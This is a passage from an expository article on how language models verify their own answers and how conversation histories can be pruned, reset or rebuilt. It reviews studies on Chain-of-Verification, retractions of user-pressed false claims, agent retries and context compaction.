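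Asking each verification question three times and taking the majority verdict would raise the accuracy of each check from 85% to 94% if the checks erred independently, but it would not correct the two shared errors. Repeated checks can be far from independent. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight open models judge their own solutions to reasoning problems, with each verdict covering a whole solution rather than a factored check. A single verdict caught 68.3% of the wrong solutions and approved 66.9% of the right ones. A majority vote of nine independent verdicts would have raised these figures to about 88% and 86%, but the actual vote reached only 70.2% and 69.9%, apparently because the models repeatedly misjudged the same solutions.

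Requiring more negative verdicts before a correction protected more right answers but left more wrong ones unfixed. When one negative verdict out of nine was enough to trigger a correction, the procedure fixed 8.1% of the wrong answers and made 21.4% of the right ones wrong. When all nine had to be negative, those figures fell to 3.5% and 6.0%.

### Open questions and yes/no questions

A verification question can bring the false claim back into the fresh context if it includes the claim, as "Was John F. Kennedy Jr. born in Boston?" does. Models tend to agree with what a question implies. When Dhuliawala and colleagues asked ChatGPT this question, it said yes, then mentioned in the same reply that he was born at a hospital in Washington, D.C. When they asked where he was born, it answered Washington. The early "yes" resembles the premature first words in the snowballing experiment.

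On the harder list questions, the factored variant's accuracy varied with the wording of the checking questions. When the model wrote its own open questions, 22% of the names in the final lists were right. The share was 19% when it wrote yes/no questions and 16% when a fixed template asked whether a name answered the original question. In the joint variant, where the model could see the draft, open and yes/no questions both gave 15%.

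Yes/no checks are too lenient if the model tends to agree and too strict if it tends to say no. A tester can detect either tendency by asking about true claims as well as false ones.

Open questions can also expose a false claim when the model doesn't know the right answer, as long as it doesn't repeat the same wrong one. If the draft says that a minor official took office in 1871 and the separate answer is 1868, the two conflict even if both are wrong. This is enough reason to withdraw 1871, but it doesn't establish that 1868 is correct. When the separate answer comes from the same model's memory, it is often safer to delete the year or mark it as uncertain than to replace it.

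Open questions also make the comparison harder. In the New York example, the model answered that Trump was born in Queens. A program that searched this answer for "New York" could reject a true claim, so the comparison must take into account that Queens is part of the city. Factor-and-revise has the model make the comparison, and it may make mistakes at this step too.

### Splitting an answer without losing its meaning

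A checker can easily miss one false statement among many true ones when reading a whole answer at once, but a claim that is too small may lose the meaning it had in the draft. "He resigned in the same year" can't be checked without knowing who resigned and which year is meant. Radhakrishnan and colleagues noticed that their model sometimes wrote subquestions that nobody could answer without the original context, and sometimes repeated them without making them clearer.

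A false claim can pass its check if the context that made it false is missing. For example, "Tbilisi is the capital of Georgia" is true of the country but wrong in an answer to someone travelling in the American South. The verification question therefore has to include the details that determine the claim's meaning, such as the full name, the date or the state, but not the draft's answer.

Some errors exist only in the connection between two claims. George and Stuhlmüller found summaries with sentences that implied a link between two independent findings. If a program splits such a sentence in two, each half passes its check and the false link is never checked. In that part of their work, they treated whole sentences as claims, mainly to save computation, and this kept the links intact.

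The splitting step can accidentally correct a claim. A model that restates "Kennedy was born in Boston" in its own words may write "Washington" instead, and the checker then approves a claim that the draft never made. The detector in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) guards against this by copying claims word for word. But this keeps unclear pronouns, so a program that copies claims must add the missing names separately.

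Reasoning is harder to split than a list of facts, because each step may depend on the one before. Samanta and colleagues had models write their reasoning one complete step at a time instead of as continuous text. When told that the answer was wrong, the models named a step at or before the first error in 60% to 80% of cases, compared with 30% to 45% for continuous text. Other models, not human annotators, had located the errors, and these figures include cases where the model named too early a step.

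### When the final rewrite restores the falsehood

The false claim usually returns to the context after the separate checks. In the factored variant, the prompt for the final rewrite contains the original passage, followed by the verification questions and answers, which are introduced with the words "From another source". The model has to detect the conflict and choose which version to keep. It may copy the false claim from the draft even though its own verification answer contradicts it.

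The biography results suggest that this happened often. The factored variant and factor-and-revise both answered their questions without seeing the draft, but factor-and-revise did 7.7 points better. Getting an explicit verdict on each claim before rewriting the text, instead of having to find the conflicts while writing, apparently helped the model. That gain was more than twice the gain from hiding the draft during the checks.

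Samanta and colleagues similarly found that a model solving reasoning problems reached the right answer two to four times as often when it restarted from a point before its first error as when the retained text still contained that error. The comparison may exaggerate the effect, since models probably locate errors more accurately in problems they can solve.

A safer procedure keeps the rejected wording out of the final prompt so that the model can't copy it. A program can collect the claims labelled consistent, add any corrections from a reliable source, and ask a fresh instance to write the answer from that list alone. However, the new instance may invent details to connect the claims, and it can't restore true claims that the checks wrongly rejected.

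A procedure also needs a rule for unclear results. Samanta and colleagues examined cases in which a model had judged its solution wrong but then couldn't find a wrong step. By that point, repeated corrections had made 51.3% of the initially correct answers wrong and fixed 2.0% of the initially wrong ones. When they returned to the model's first answer in these cases, and in cases that reached the attempt limit, the procedure fixed more answers than it made wrong.

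### Tests on newer models

The tests on lists and biographies used a 2023 model, and the newer tests cover other kinds of task. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, published in 2025, applied Chain-of-Verification to models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Average accuracy across the models rose from 86.5% to 92.2% on GSM8K and from 80.8% to 83.0% on HotpotQA, but fell from 80.0% to 78.5% on CommonSenseQA.

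These figures are weak evidence about fresh contexts, because the benchmark lists only one call per problem for the method. The model must have drafted, checked and revised its answer in a single context, as in the joint variant or a simpler one. The largest gain, from 18.6% to 37.4% on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, is also suspicious, because these questions normally have four options and random guessing would average 25%, which is above the starting accuracy.

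In 2026, Samanta and colleagues compared their own method with Chain-of-Verification on six sets of problems in mathematics, science and common sense. Their method returns to the step before the suspected error and continues from there. It improved accuracy more than Chain-of-Verification did with seven of the eight models, all except the smallest, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The problems required reasoning, whereas Dhuliawala and colleagues had designed Chain-of-Verification for directly stated facts.

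### Answers from memory, from documents and from tools

All these verification answers except those on paper summaries come from the model's own memory, so they can't correct an error that the original claim and the check share. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) train models to make such checks themselves and to decline to answer when the results conflict, but this method also depends on what the model already knows. The check needs external feedback to supply a missing fact.

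CRITIC (Gou et al., 2023) was an early general method of this kind. The model writes an answer, sends parts of it to a tool such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and uses the result to criticise and revise the answer. The tool's output adds new evidence to the context, but the original answer stays there too, so CRITIC doesn't remove the model's tendency to stick to it.

Dhuliawala and colleagues didn't give their model any tools, but they compared it with PerplexityAI, a service that answers from search results. In the biography test, 61.6% of PerplexityAI's facts were supported, compared with 71.4% for Llama with factor-and-revise, but PerplexityAI did better on very rare facts. The underlying models differ, so this isn't a clean test of retrieval, but the pattern is consistent with models being able to check well-known facts from memory and needing documents for obscure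 ones.

The 2025 benchmark allows a closer comparison. It gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet right and wrong answers from three of its test sets and applied either Chain-of-Verification or RARR. RARR is an older method that searches for evidence about the claims in a text and edits those the evidence contradicts. The last row of the table follows from the break-even condition.

| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Chain-of-Verification, from memory | RARR, with search |
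|---|---|---|
| Repair rate | 40.8% | 47.1% |
| Harm rate | 7.5% | 4.5% |
| Raises accuracy if it starts below | 84% | 91% |

Search lowered the harm rate on all three sets. It raised the repair rate from 36.0% to 49.3% on the mathematics questions but barely changed it on the science questions or on HotpotQA, where one would expect documents to help most. The answers seem to have come from several models, so the rates may not apply to Claude's own errors.

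Using a tool doesn't guarantee an improvement either. Across the models in the same benchmark, CRITIC raised average accuracy by 1.8 points on CommonSenseQA but lowered it by 9.0 points on GSM8K. RARR did better than Chain-of-Verification on four of the seven test sets and worse on three. The researchers also sorted the failures of all the correction methods on two of the test sets and found that 22.0% involved outdated or incorrect evidence from a search.

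If a retrieved document repeats a popular misconception that the model also learned in training, checking the claim against that document will confirm the falsehood. The model can also misread the right document. A third of GPT-4's objections to the paper summaries were wrong, even though it had the abstracts.

Newer systems use the same tools to produce an answer and to check it, but with different queries. *VeriHarness* (2026), which concerns multi-step tasks for AI systems, explains why a model can usefully verify its own work this way. Several attempts at the same task reveal where their claims disagree, and the verifier can then look up the disputed point or repeat the calculation, which may turn up evidence that every attempt missed. *VeriHarness* examines disputed claims in one context and claims shared by all the attempts in another. The second check matters for shared errors, because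 a verifier that investigated only disagreements would never examine them.

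## Telling the model to disregard a claim, or deleting the history

A user who notices a false claim in a conversation usually tells the model to ignore it, which leaves the claim in the context. The alternative is to delete the messages that contain it. Anyone can remove the whole history by starting a new conversation, and a developer can also remove only part of it before calling the model again.

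*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) compared the two approaches on multiple-choice questions. The false claim comes from a user, who presses a wrong answer on the model and later withdraws it. The model usually gives in before the user withdraws the answer, so by then both have stated the false claim in the conversation.

### Measuring what remains after a retraction

Shnaidman tested seven open-weight models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families. Each answered 500 questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 500 from MMLU-Pro, a harder set of exam questions from many fields. For each question, Shnaidman picked one wrong option at random in advance and used it with every model.

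The user first wrote that the wrong option might be the answer, then that they were pretty sure it was, and finally that it was definitely correct. The model answered again after each message, and its answers stayed in the conversation. The user then suggested that the model ignore this preference. After the model answered once more, the user gave the instruction being tested.

Shnaidman didn't let the models write out their final answers, but measured the probability of each option letter as the next token and rescaled these so that they added up to 1. If w is the wrong answer that the user pressed, the leftover influence is

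Δ = P(w | context after the recovery method) − P(w | clean context)

Shnaidman calls this the hysteresis gap. A gap of zero means that the model is no more likely to choose w than if the user had never argued for it. Subtracting the clean value is necessary because the model is inclined to choose some wrong answers even when no one has argued for them.

The table shows the average probability of the pressed answer in six of the 14 combinations. The last column gives this probability after the user told the model to reset the conversation, ignore the earlier preference completely and answer only from factual knowledge.

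| Model and test set | Clean context | After the strongest pressure | After the reset instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, MMLU-Pro | 9.1% | 91.5% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MMLU-Pro | 9.1% | 92.5% | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MMLU-Pro | 8.4% | 95.7% | 35.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Pro | 8.5% | 97.2% | 26.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 9.6% | 92.6% | 10.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, TruthfulQA | 8.7% | 23.9% | 9.6% |

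The reset instruction nearly always helped, but the size of the improvement varied greatly. The average remaining gap over all 14 combinations was 30.3 percentage points. It was about 43 points on MMLU-Pro and 17 or 18 on TruthfulQA, perhaps because the models had less reliable knowledge of the material in MMLU-Pro, the harder set. Many of the errors after the reset were on questions the model could answer in a clean context. Mistral-7B got 32.6% of the MMLU-Pro questions right in a clean context, but it got four fifths of those wrong after the pressure and the reset.

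Several control experiments narrow down the cause. An equally long conversation without the false claim left no gap, so length alone wasn't responsible. When the user pressed the right answer just as insistently, the models gave it an average probability of 75.5% after the reset. A single earlier remark that some people mention the wrong option left a gap of 16.5 points, about half the effect of the full pressure. With the smallest Qwen model, Shnaidman also shuffled the option letters after the pressure. The model chose the old letter about as often as chance, but it still chose the text of the pressed answer 55% to 60% of the time, so the influence came mainly from the claim's content.

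### Eight recovery methods

Shnaidman applied eight recovery methods and counted how many of the 14 combinations returned to their clean behaviour.

| Method | What the model reads before the final question | Restored |
|---|---|---|
| Reset instruction | The whole history and a request to ignore the user's preference | 2 of 14 |
| Retraction | The whole history and the user's admission that the claim was wrong | 2 of 14 |
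| System reset | The whole history and a system instruction to ignore unsupported claims | 2 of 14 |
| Self-verification | The whole history and a request to check the options internally | 3 of 14 |
| Neutral summary | A note that some options were discussed and no user claim is verified | 11 of 14 |
| Reconstruction | The question, the options and a note that user claims are excluded | 12 of 14 |
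| Truncation | Only the reset instruction | 14 of 14 |
| Deletion | Nothing | 14 of 14 |

A result counted as "restored" only if the gap was within 2.5 points of zero and accuracy was at most one point below the clean level. The probability of the right answer and two measures of the model's certainty also had to stay close to their clean values. A method could therefore remove most of the false claim's influence and still fail. With the reset instruction, for example, Qwen2.5-7B had a gap of only 1.1 points on TruthfulQA, but its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 66.6%.

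The published figures don't quite fit the stated rule. After the reset instruction, only Gemma-2-9B on TruthfulQA had both a gap within 2.5 points of zero and an accuracy that could have passed. The count of two is correct only if it includes Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, where the pressed answer ended up 5.8 points less likely than in the clean context. Gemma's success is weak evidence of recovery, since the pressure had barely changed the model's answers.

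Deletion's perfect score, 14 out of 14, was certain in advance, because its prompt is identical to the clean prompt and the model has to give the same probabilities. Truncation also scored perfectly, but it keeps the reset instruction and removes the text the instruction refers to, so its result shows only that this instruction does no harm by itself.

The neutral summary is a fixed text that never names the pressed answer, so the false claim can't have caused its three failures. Presumably the changed wording shifted the models' answers a little. The same applies to reconstruction's two failures. Both methods look more practical than deletion, but Shnaidman wrote the replacement texts in advance. The experiment doesn't test summaries that a model writes from a real conversation, which could easily repeat the false claim.

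The self-verification result is weak evidence about whether asking a model to check itself helps. Shnaidman told the model to verify the answer "internally" and return only a letter, then scored that letter immediately. The model never wrote out a check, so it had no reasoning to set against the earlier conversation. Letting the model work through the question again might work better.

### Removing the false turns one at a time

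For five combinations with large gaps, Shnaidman also removed the user's pressure step by step, starting with the strongest message, while keeping the reset instruction in place.

| What remained in the context | Average gap |
|---|---|
| All three pressure messages | 46.2 points |
| The weak and medium messages | 40.8 points |
| The weak message only | 27.8 points |
| None of the pressure messages | 0.1 points |

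In the mildest message, the user says only that they think the answer might be the wrong option and asks the model to reconsider. This message alone still produced 60% of the full effect, even though the user had since asked the model to ignore it. Deleting the worst part of a conversation can leave much of the problem in place, so anyone who edits a history needs to look for every mention of the claim, including tentative ones. The test always removed the strongest message first, so it doesn't show how much effect that message would have had alone.

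### Adding the right answer instead

Shnaidman then kept the whole history and added a block of text labelled as trusted evidence, built from the test set's answer key or reference information. This worked much better than any instruction.

| All 14 combinations | Reset instruction | Reset instruction with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 36.8% | 92.9% |
| Pressed answer chosen | 41.2% | 4.3% |
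| Right in the clean context but wrong now | 27.0% | 1.8% |

The evidence effectively states the answer, so the condition measures whether a model can use a correct statement when a false one is also in its context. It mostly can, though the old claim may still have had some effect, since the pressed answer accounted for more than half of the remaining errors. A real system would have to find the evidence itself and would sometimes fail.

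On MMLU-Pro, removing a false claim's influence was not enough to lead the models to the truth. The seven models averaged 22.1% accuracy after the reset instruction. Deleting the history removed the conversation's influence completely, but this only returned accuracy to the clean level of about 37%, because the models couldn't answer the other questions correctly to begin with. With the evidence, they averaged 90.3%, even though the false claim was still in the conversation.

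Deleting the history also can't help if the question itself causes the error, as with the question about the capital of Georgia or the yes/no question about 9677. In such cases, the user needs to ask a better question in the new conversation.

### The user's pressure and the model's own answers

The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the model sticking to its own claim. By the end, the history contains three messages in which the user argues for the wrong answer, and usually several replies in which the model accepts it. Shnaidman acknowledges that the design can't separate their effects. In the control with a single remark, the model never endorsed the wrong option, and the gap was about half as large. But that control also lacked the user's insistence and the repetition, so the reduction isn't necessarily due to the absence of the model's own wrong answers.

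There are other reasons not to read the counts of 2 and 14 as success rates for ordinary conversations. All the models are small by current standards, and deployed systems from the large developers may handle a retraction better. The models answered with single letters and no reasoning beforehand, and the user's messages followed a template. When Shnaidman tried open-ended questions, the effect was weaker and depended more on the model. The more general finding is that a model may keep using a claim after the user has withdrawn it, and that starting a new conversation is an easy way to check for this.

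### Why a failed attempt can spoil the next one

The same choice arises when an agent retries a failed task. An agent is a model that works through many steps with tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code. The failed attempt normally stays in its context, along with any false conclusions the agent drew.

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, describes the cost with a simple model. A task has T steps, and all of them must succeed. In a clean context each step goes wrong with probability ε₀. After a failed attempt the probability rises to ε₁. The chances that a whole attempt succeeds are then

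p₀ = (1 − ε₀)ᵀ in a clean context

p₁ = (1 − ε₁)ᵀ after a failure

The agent fails overall only if every attempt fails. The first attempt is clean in any case, and the later ones are clean only if the software clears the history. The chance of success within K attempts is therefore

history kept: 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹

history cleared: 1 − (1 − p₀)ᴷ

Suppose a task has ten steps, with an error rate of 5% per step in a clean context and 10% after a failure.

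| | History kept | History cleared |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt succeeds | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| A retry succeeds | 34.9% | 59.9% |
| Success within two attempts | 73.9% | 83.9% |
| Attempts needed for a 95% chance | 6 | 4 |

Keeping the history raises the error rate by five percentage points per step, which lowers the retry's chance of success by 25 points because the errors accumulate over ten steps. In a single-step task, allowing one retry would give a success rate of 99.5% with the history and 99.75% without it, so clearing the history would hardly matter.

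The advantage of clearing follows directly from the model's assumption that a failed attempt makes the next one worse. But a failed attempt sometimes makes the next one better, because it may contain an error message that reveals the cause of the problem, or rule out an approach that the agent would otherwise repeat. If this makes ε₁ lower than ε₀, keeping the history is better.

Yang supports the assumption with results from a coding agent that solved 76.1% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If all the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, it would have solved 98.6%. Setting p₁ to 11.3% makes the restart model match the 81.2% exactly, but a model with one free value can always be made to match one number. Differences in difficulty could explain the shortfall too, since an agent that can't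 solve a problem once will probably fail again in any context. Two other agents, whose retries started fresh, fell even further short of the independent prediction. One solved 33.2% on the first attempt and 49.5% within five, where independence would give 86.7%. The coding results therefore don't show whether the failed attempts did any harm, or how much. Some of Yang's longer proofs also contain sign errors, though the two formulas above follow directly from the definitions.

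### When to restart

Clearing the whole context also discards correct work. Yang's formulas don't account for this loss because every retry begins at the first step. Suppose the agent in the example fails after completing five of its ten steps correctly. If it continues in the old context, it has a 59.0% chance of finishing (0.9⁵). Restarting all ten steps gives about the same chance, 59.9%. Continuing is better only if fewer than five steps remain. But if the agent could take the five finished steps into a clean context, its chance would rise to 77.4% (0.95⁵).

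Lu, Li and colleagues tested a restart of this kind in *DR-DCI* (2026). Their agent, based on the small model GPT-5.4 nano, answers difficult research questions by copying documents into a working folder and searching them. A restart deletes the conversation but keeps the folder, and a new instance answers the question from those documents.

Lu and colleagues restarted the agent only if it rated its confidence at 70 or lower out of 100 and said that it couldn't find the answer or lacked the evidence. This applied to 49 of 830 questions. None of the 49 had a right answer before the restart, and 17 did afterwards, which raised total accuracy from 71.2% to 73.3% for an extra $4.44. They didn't restart on low confidence alone, because 27 of the other 127 low-confidence answers were right. In a pilot, restarting indiscriminately had turned some right answers into wrong ones.

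This trigger works well because an agent that declines to answer has no correct answer to lose, so the harm rate is zero without using the answer key. But it misses the errors that matter most for commitment, because an agent that firmly believes a false claim won't report that it lacks evidence. Of the agent's 239 wrong or missing answers, 90 had confidence above 70. The test also didn't compare restarting with continuing in the old context, so some of the 17 repairs may be due to the second try rather than the clean start.

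Another option is to let the agent decide when to compact its context, which means replacing it with a summary. In long tasks, the software usually does this when the context gets too long. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) criticises both common rules for timing compaction. Errors may already have influenced many steps if the software waits until the context is almost full. Compacting at fixed intervals may interrupt the agent in the middle of a subtask and delete information it still needs.

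Ma, Aster and colleagues (2026), in *Traverse*, trained a 35-billion-parameter web-search agent to decide when to reset its context. It can call a tool that saves a structured note, clears the context and continues with only the question and the note. In one example, the agent was looking for a Japanese baseball player and had assumed that he was on his team's current roster. After several failed searches, it wrote, "I'm running in circles," and saved a note that the assumption had failed and that the player might have left the team. After the reset, it found him among the former players.

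On 185 questions, the agent averaged 65.2% when it chose its own resets and 55.0% when the software compacted its context automatically at 90% of capacity. It typically made its first reset after 67 turns, whereas the first automatic compaction came after 217. It also used more turns per question when it chose its own resets, 218 compared with 112. The extra computation alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because a majority vote over three runs with automatic compaction, which take about 337 turns in total, reached only 56.2%. Ma and colleagues had trained the agent on this kind of reset, which may have put it at a disadvantage under automatic compaction.

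An untrained model may not notice that it needs a reset. *CTXAgent* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models with a compaction tool didn't notice on their own that their context had deteriorated. The researchers had to prompt them at fixed intervals and add an automatic reset as a backstop, though they thought stronger models might not need this.

Developers offer simpler rules for people who work with a model directly. Anthropic's *best practices* for its coding assistant, Claude Code, warn that as the context fills up, performance falls and the model may forget instructions or make more mistakes. According to the website AI Productivity, the company also advises users to act after correcting the model more than twice on the same issue, because by then failed approaches clutter the context. *Claude Code Tips and Best Practices*, a guide written by a user, recommends clearing the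 session after two failed corrections and writing a better first prompt that includes what the user has learned.

These are rules of thumb, and none of the experiments above tested the number two. Rewriting the prompt is at least as important as clearing the session, because a clean context with the old prompt only returns the model to its clean baseline.

### What to carry over

A summary can carry the false claim into the new context. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes this problem in an agent that played Pokémon. False information about the game state got into the agent's goals and summaries, where it could take a very long time to undo, and the agent became fixated on impossible or irrelevant goals. Summarizing can also make such an error harder to detect, because the summary may keep the conclusion and drop the observations that would have contradicted it.

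A summary can also leave out something the agent needs. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tracked whether three rules for a task survived repeated compaction. On average, about one was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. Yet in two models with very long contexts, changing the compaction threshold made no meaningful difference to performance on existing benchmarks, and no other strategy consistently did better than the default summary. The benchmarks may not depend much on the kind of detail that compaction loses. A user's instructions are usually short enough to copy word for word into the new context, which keeps them from being lost.

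Keeping only a small part of the history can work better than keeping all of it. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a program that selects relevant passages from the history without using a model to summarise it. On Lost-in-Conversation, a test of tasks that users explain over several messages, two models scored 19.8 and 41.2 points higher with the selected passages than with the full history, and 10.0 and 30.8 points higher than with a summary. The selected passages averaged fewer than 100 tokens, compared with more than 1,000 for the full history. On longer programming sessions, the gains over the full history were only 4.1 and 0.8 points.

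In its saved note, the Traverse agent marks facts as verified, conflicting or partial, and separately lists the leads it hasn't followed, the dead ends and the next step. This makes it less likely to treat a guess as a fact after the reset. But the agent assigns the labels itself, so a false claim that it considers verified enters the new context with a stronger endorsement than before. Facts that come with a source are safer to carry over, since the next instance can check them.

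Whether to record a rejected claim depends on the task. For a single factual question, it is safer to leave the false answer out of the new context, because in Shnaidman's experiment an earlier message that called an option unsupported or incorrect still raised that option's probability by 7.2 points after the reset. In a long search, an agent with no record of its dead ends will probably explore them again. It can record each rejected candidate with the evidence against it, so that the next instance has a reason to reject the candidate as well as a reminder that it exists. Ma and colleagues describe a search that succeeded after the agent turned its reasons for rejecting earlier candidates into search terms.

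## Removing the assistant's messages or rebuilding the conversation

Deleting a whole conversation also deletes the user's instructions, which are usually its most reliable part. A developer can keep them by removing only the model's earlier replies, which researchers call assistant omission, or by having a program rebuild the conversation around what the user asked for. Most tests of these methods use conversations in which the model answers before the user has supplied all the details.

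### Early answers to incomplete requests

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split each of 600 tasks into pieces that a simulated user revealed one message at a time. One task is to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and gives the rate, the target and the melting in later messages. A model that answers before it learns about the melting will answer three hours. The correct answer is five, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour.

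The tasks covered programming, database queries, function calls, school mathematics, table captions and document summaries. Fifteen models attempted each task ten times in three forms: the original text, the pieces listed in a single message, and the pieces spread over several messages. The models kept 95.1% of their original score when the pieces were listed in one message, but spreading them over several messages lowered the score by 39% on average. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 91.7% to 70.7% on mathematics and from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries.

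The scoring favored the models because the simulation ended as soon as any answer was right. A model could guess after every message and needed to be right only once.

Laban and Hayashi attribute the losses to several behaviors. The models proposed complete solutions too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied too heavily on these first attempts. They also gave less weight to the middle of the conversation than to its beginning and end. Long replies made the losses worse by adding more assumptions. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others, and their replies were a third longer.

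Translation was an exception. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a document about as well when the user supplied it two sentences at a time as when the user supplied it all at once. A model can translate most sentences without relying on its earlier translations, just as it can describe a person's films correctly after getting their birth date wrong.

Most of these errors are misreadings of a request rather than false statements about the world. "Three hours" is a correct answer to what the user has said so far. It resembles the answer "Tbilisi" to the traveller who meant the American state. The difference is that here the user later supplies the missing detail, and the model may still keep its first interpretation. The clean baseline is the score when the user provides everything in one message.

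Repeating the user's information helps, but it doesn't restore that baseline. The table gives the average score on four of the tasks.

| How the user gives the information | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original text in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces listed in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, then all repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
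| Each message repeats all earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |

When the user repeats everything at the end, the last message contains the same information as the single message in the second row, but the scores are 17.9 and 14.3 points lower. The main difference is the old conversation before it. A user who restates a request clearly can therefore still get a worse answer than one who starts a new conversation.

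Laban and Hayashi advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything it has been told, then paste the result into a new conversation. Some of the benefit may come from chance, because the same model's good and bad runs on the same split task differed by about 50 points.

Newer models still lose accuracy. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison and measured average drops of 13.7 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16.4 for Grok 4.5. GPT-4o lost 19.3 points in this test but about 28 in the original, so the newer models' smaller drops may be partly due to differences between the two tests.

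### Removing the assistant's side of the conversation

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, asked how much models need their own earlier replies in ordinary use. They took real conversations from the public collections WildChat and ShareLM and had four models, including GPT-5.2, write the next reply with different parts of the history. GPT-5 then compared each reply with the one the same model wrote from the full history.

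| What the model saw besides the new message | Compared with the full history |
|---|---|
| The user's messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | Often as good or better |
| The last exchange only | Often as good |
| The user's messages only | Slightly lower quality, about as relevant |
| Nothing | Much worse |

The summaries and the last exchange used about an eighth of the context. This was enough partly because many messages don't depend on the history. A language model classified 36.4% of the users' later messages as answerable without any earlier message. Others referred only to something the user had written, or gave instructions specific enough for the model to start from scratch.

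Huang and colleagues found that earlier replies can also cause context pollution by passing on errors, invented facts and habits of style. In one example, a user requested code for UMAP, a method that arranges similar data points close together, and three messages later asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model kept a setting from the UMAP code, which caused a bug in the t-SNE code. Without the earlier reply in context, it wrote the t-SNE code correctly.

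Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 replies (14.3%) as polluted, across 59 of 150 conversations. The most common problem, in 39 replies, was that the model followed an earlier interpretation instead of the user's latest instruction. In another 30, it reused unsuitable code. Only 27 replies (3.7% of the total) repeated an invented fact, the kind of commitment GPT-4 showed with its factorisation of 9677.

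To check whether the length of the history alone caused these problems, the researchers replaced the earlier replies with Wikipedia passages or unrelated code of the same length. None of the 96 replies in the three main categories then had the problems. This was almost certain, because the filler contained no earlier mistake for the model to carry over. Some of the problems might also have disappeared in a second run with the original history.

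Li and colleagues ran a better test of whether length matters, because they scored the final answers. They replaced every earlier reply in split-task conversations with the word "Acknowledged", written either once or repeatedly until it matched the length of the original. On 264 conversations, the single word raised the average score by 6.9 points and the repeated word raised it by 6.8. The old replies had therefore lowered the scores through their content, not their length.

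Removing old replies also makes some right answers wrong. On the four tasks that Li and colleagues scored as right or wrong, replacing the replies corrected 303 of 595 wrong answers (50.9%) and made 195 of 1,329 right answers wrong (14.7%), which raised accuracy from 69.1% to 74.7%. If those rates stayed the same, the method would lower the accuracy of any model that started above about 78%.

The effect varied widely by task and model. Replacing the replies raised the score for function calls by 22.3 points but lowered it for code by 13.3, and DeepSeek V3.2 lost 14.9 points over all tasks. Where scores fell, the models had presumably lost useful work of their own, such as a partly finished program, since the user's messages contained every requirement.

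Huang and colleagues found that omitting the assistant's messages recovered only part of the accuracy lost on split mathematics problems. In some of the recovered cases, the model had invented a detail and built on it, or had concluded that the problem was impossible and repeated this in later replies.

### When the next step depends on an earlier reply

Removing the assistant's messages fails when the user refers to something that only those messages contain. In one WildChat conversation, a user asked for references to support a text and later wrote, "The second one is not working." Without the earlier reply, the model cannot tell which reference the user means. The same happens when a user asks the model to change the second sentence of a draft it wrote.

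Agents depend even more on their own history, because it holds the results of their tool calls. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) reports a test on tau2-bench, in which an agent diagnoses a customer's telephone fault by calling tools. Three models, including GPT-5.4, solved between 68% and 79% of the tasks with the full conversation. With the assistant's messages removed, they solved none in 170 attempts. Each tool result disappeared from the context after the agent obtained it, so the agent repeated the same lookups until it ran out of steps.

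A program can predict for each message whether the old replies are needed. Huang and colleagues trained a small classifier to do this, using features such as the user's message, the topic and the length of the history. It retained over 99% of the full history's performance with 87% of the tokens. That saving is modest, and the classifier can only keep all the replies or drop them all.

### Rebuilding the request from the user's messages

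*ERGO* (2025) describes a method that waits for a sign of trouble and then rebuilds the request. It monitors the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token:

H = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of token x, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Entropy is zero if one token has a probability of 1, and it rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. When entropy exceeds a threshold, a language model rewrites the user's earlier messages as a single request. A new instance then answers this request without access to the old conversation.

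The trigger suits a model that becomes confused as details accumulate. It is less suitable for a model that confidently repeats a false claim, because a confident continuation has low entropy and may never reach the threshold. The measurement can also be imprecise. OpenAI's interface gave the researchers only the 20 most probable tokens, so they couldn't calculate the full sum for OpenAI's models.

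AC3, short for Agentic Conversation Context Curation, is the method proposed in *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations*. It looks for errors in the assistant's work instead of uncertainty. Before the assistant replies, a separate model call, the analyzer, carries out three steps:

1. It reads the developer's instructions and the user's messages, but none of the assistant's, and writes a complete specification of the task. If the user has changed a requirement, the specification contains only the latest version.
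2. It compares this specification with the whole conversation and lists what the assistant got right and where it went wrong.
3. It edits the context. In the version called Augment, it adds the specification and both lists to the old conversation. In the version called Reset, it discards the old conversation and gives the assistant the specification, the list of correct work and the user's latest message.

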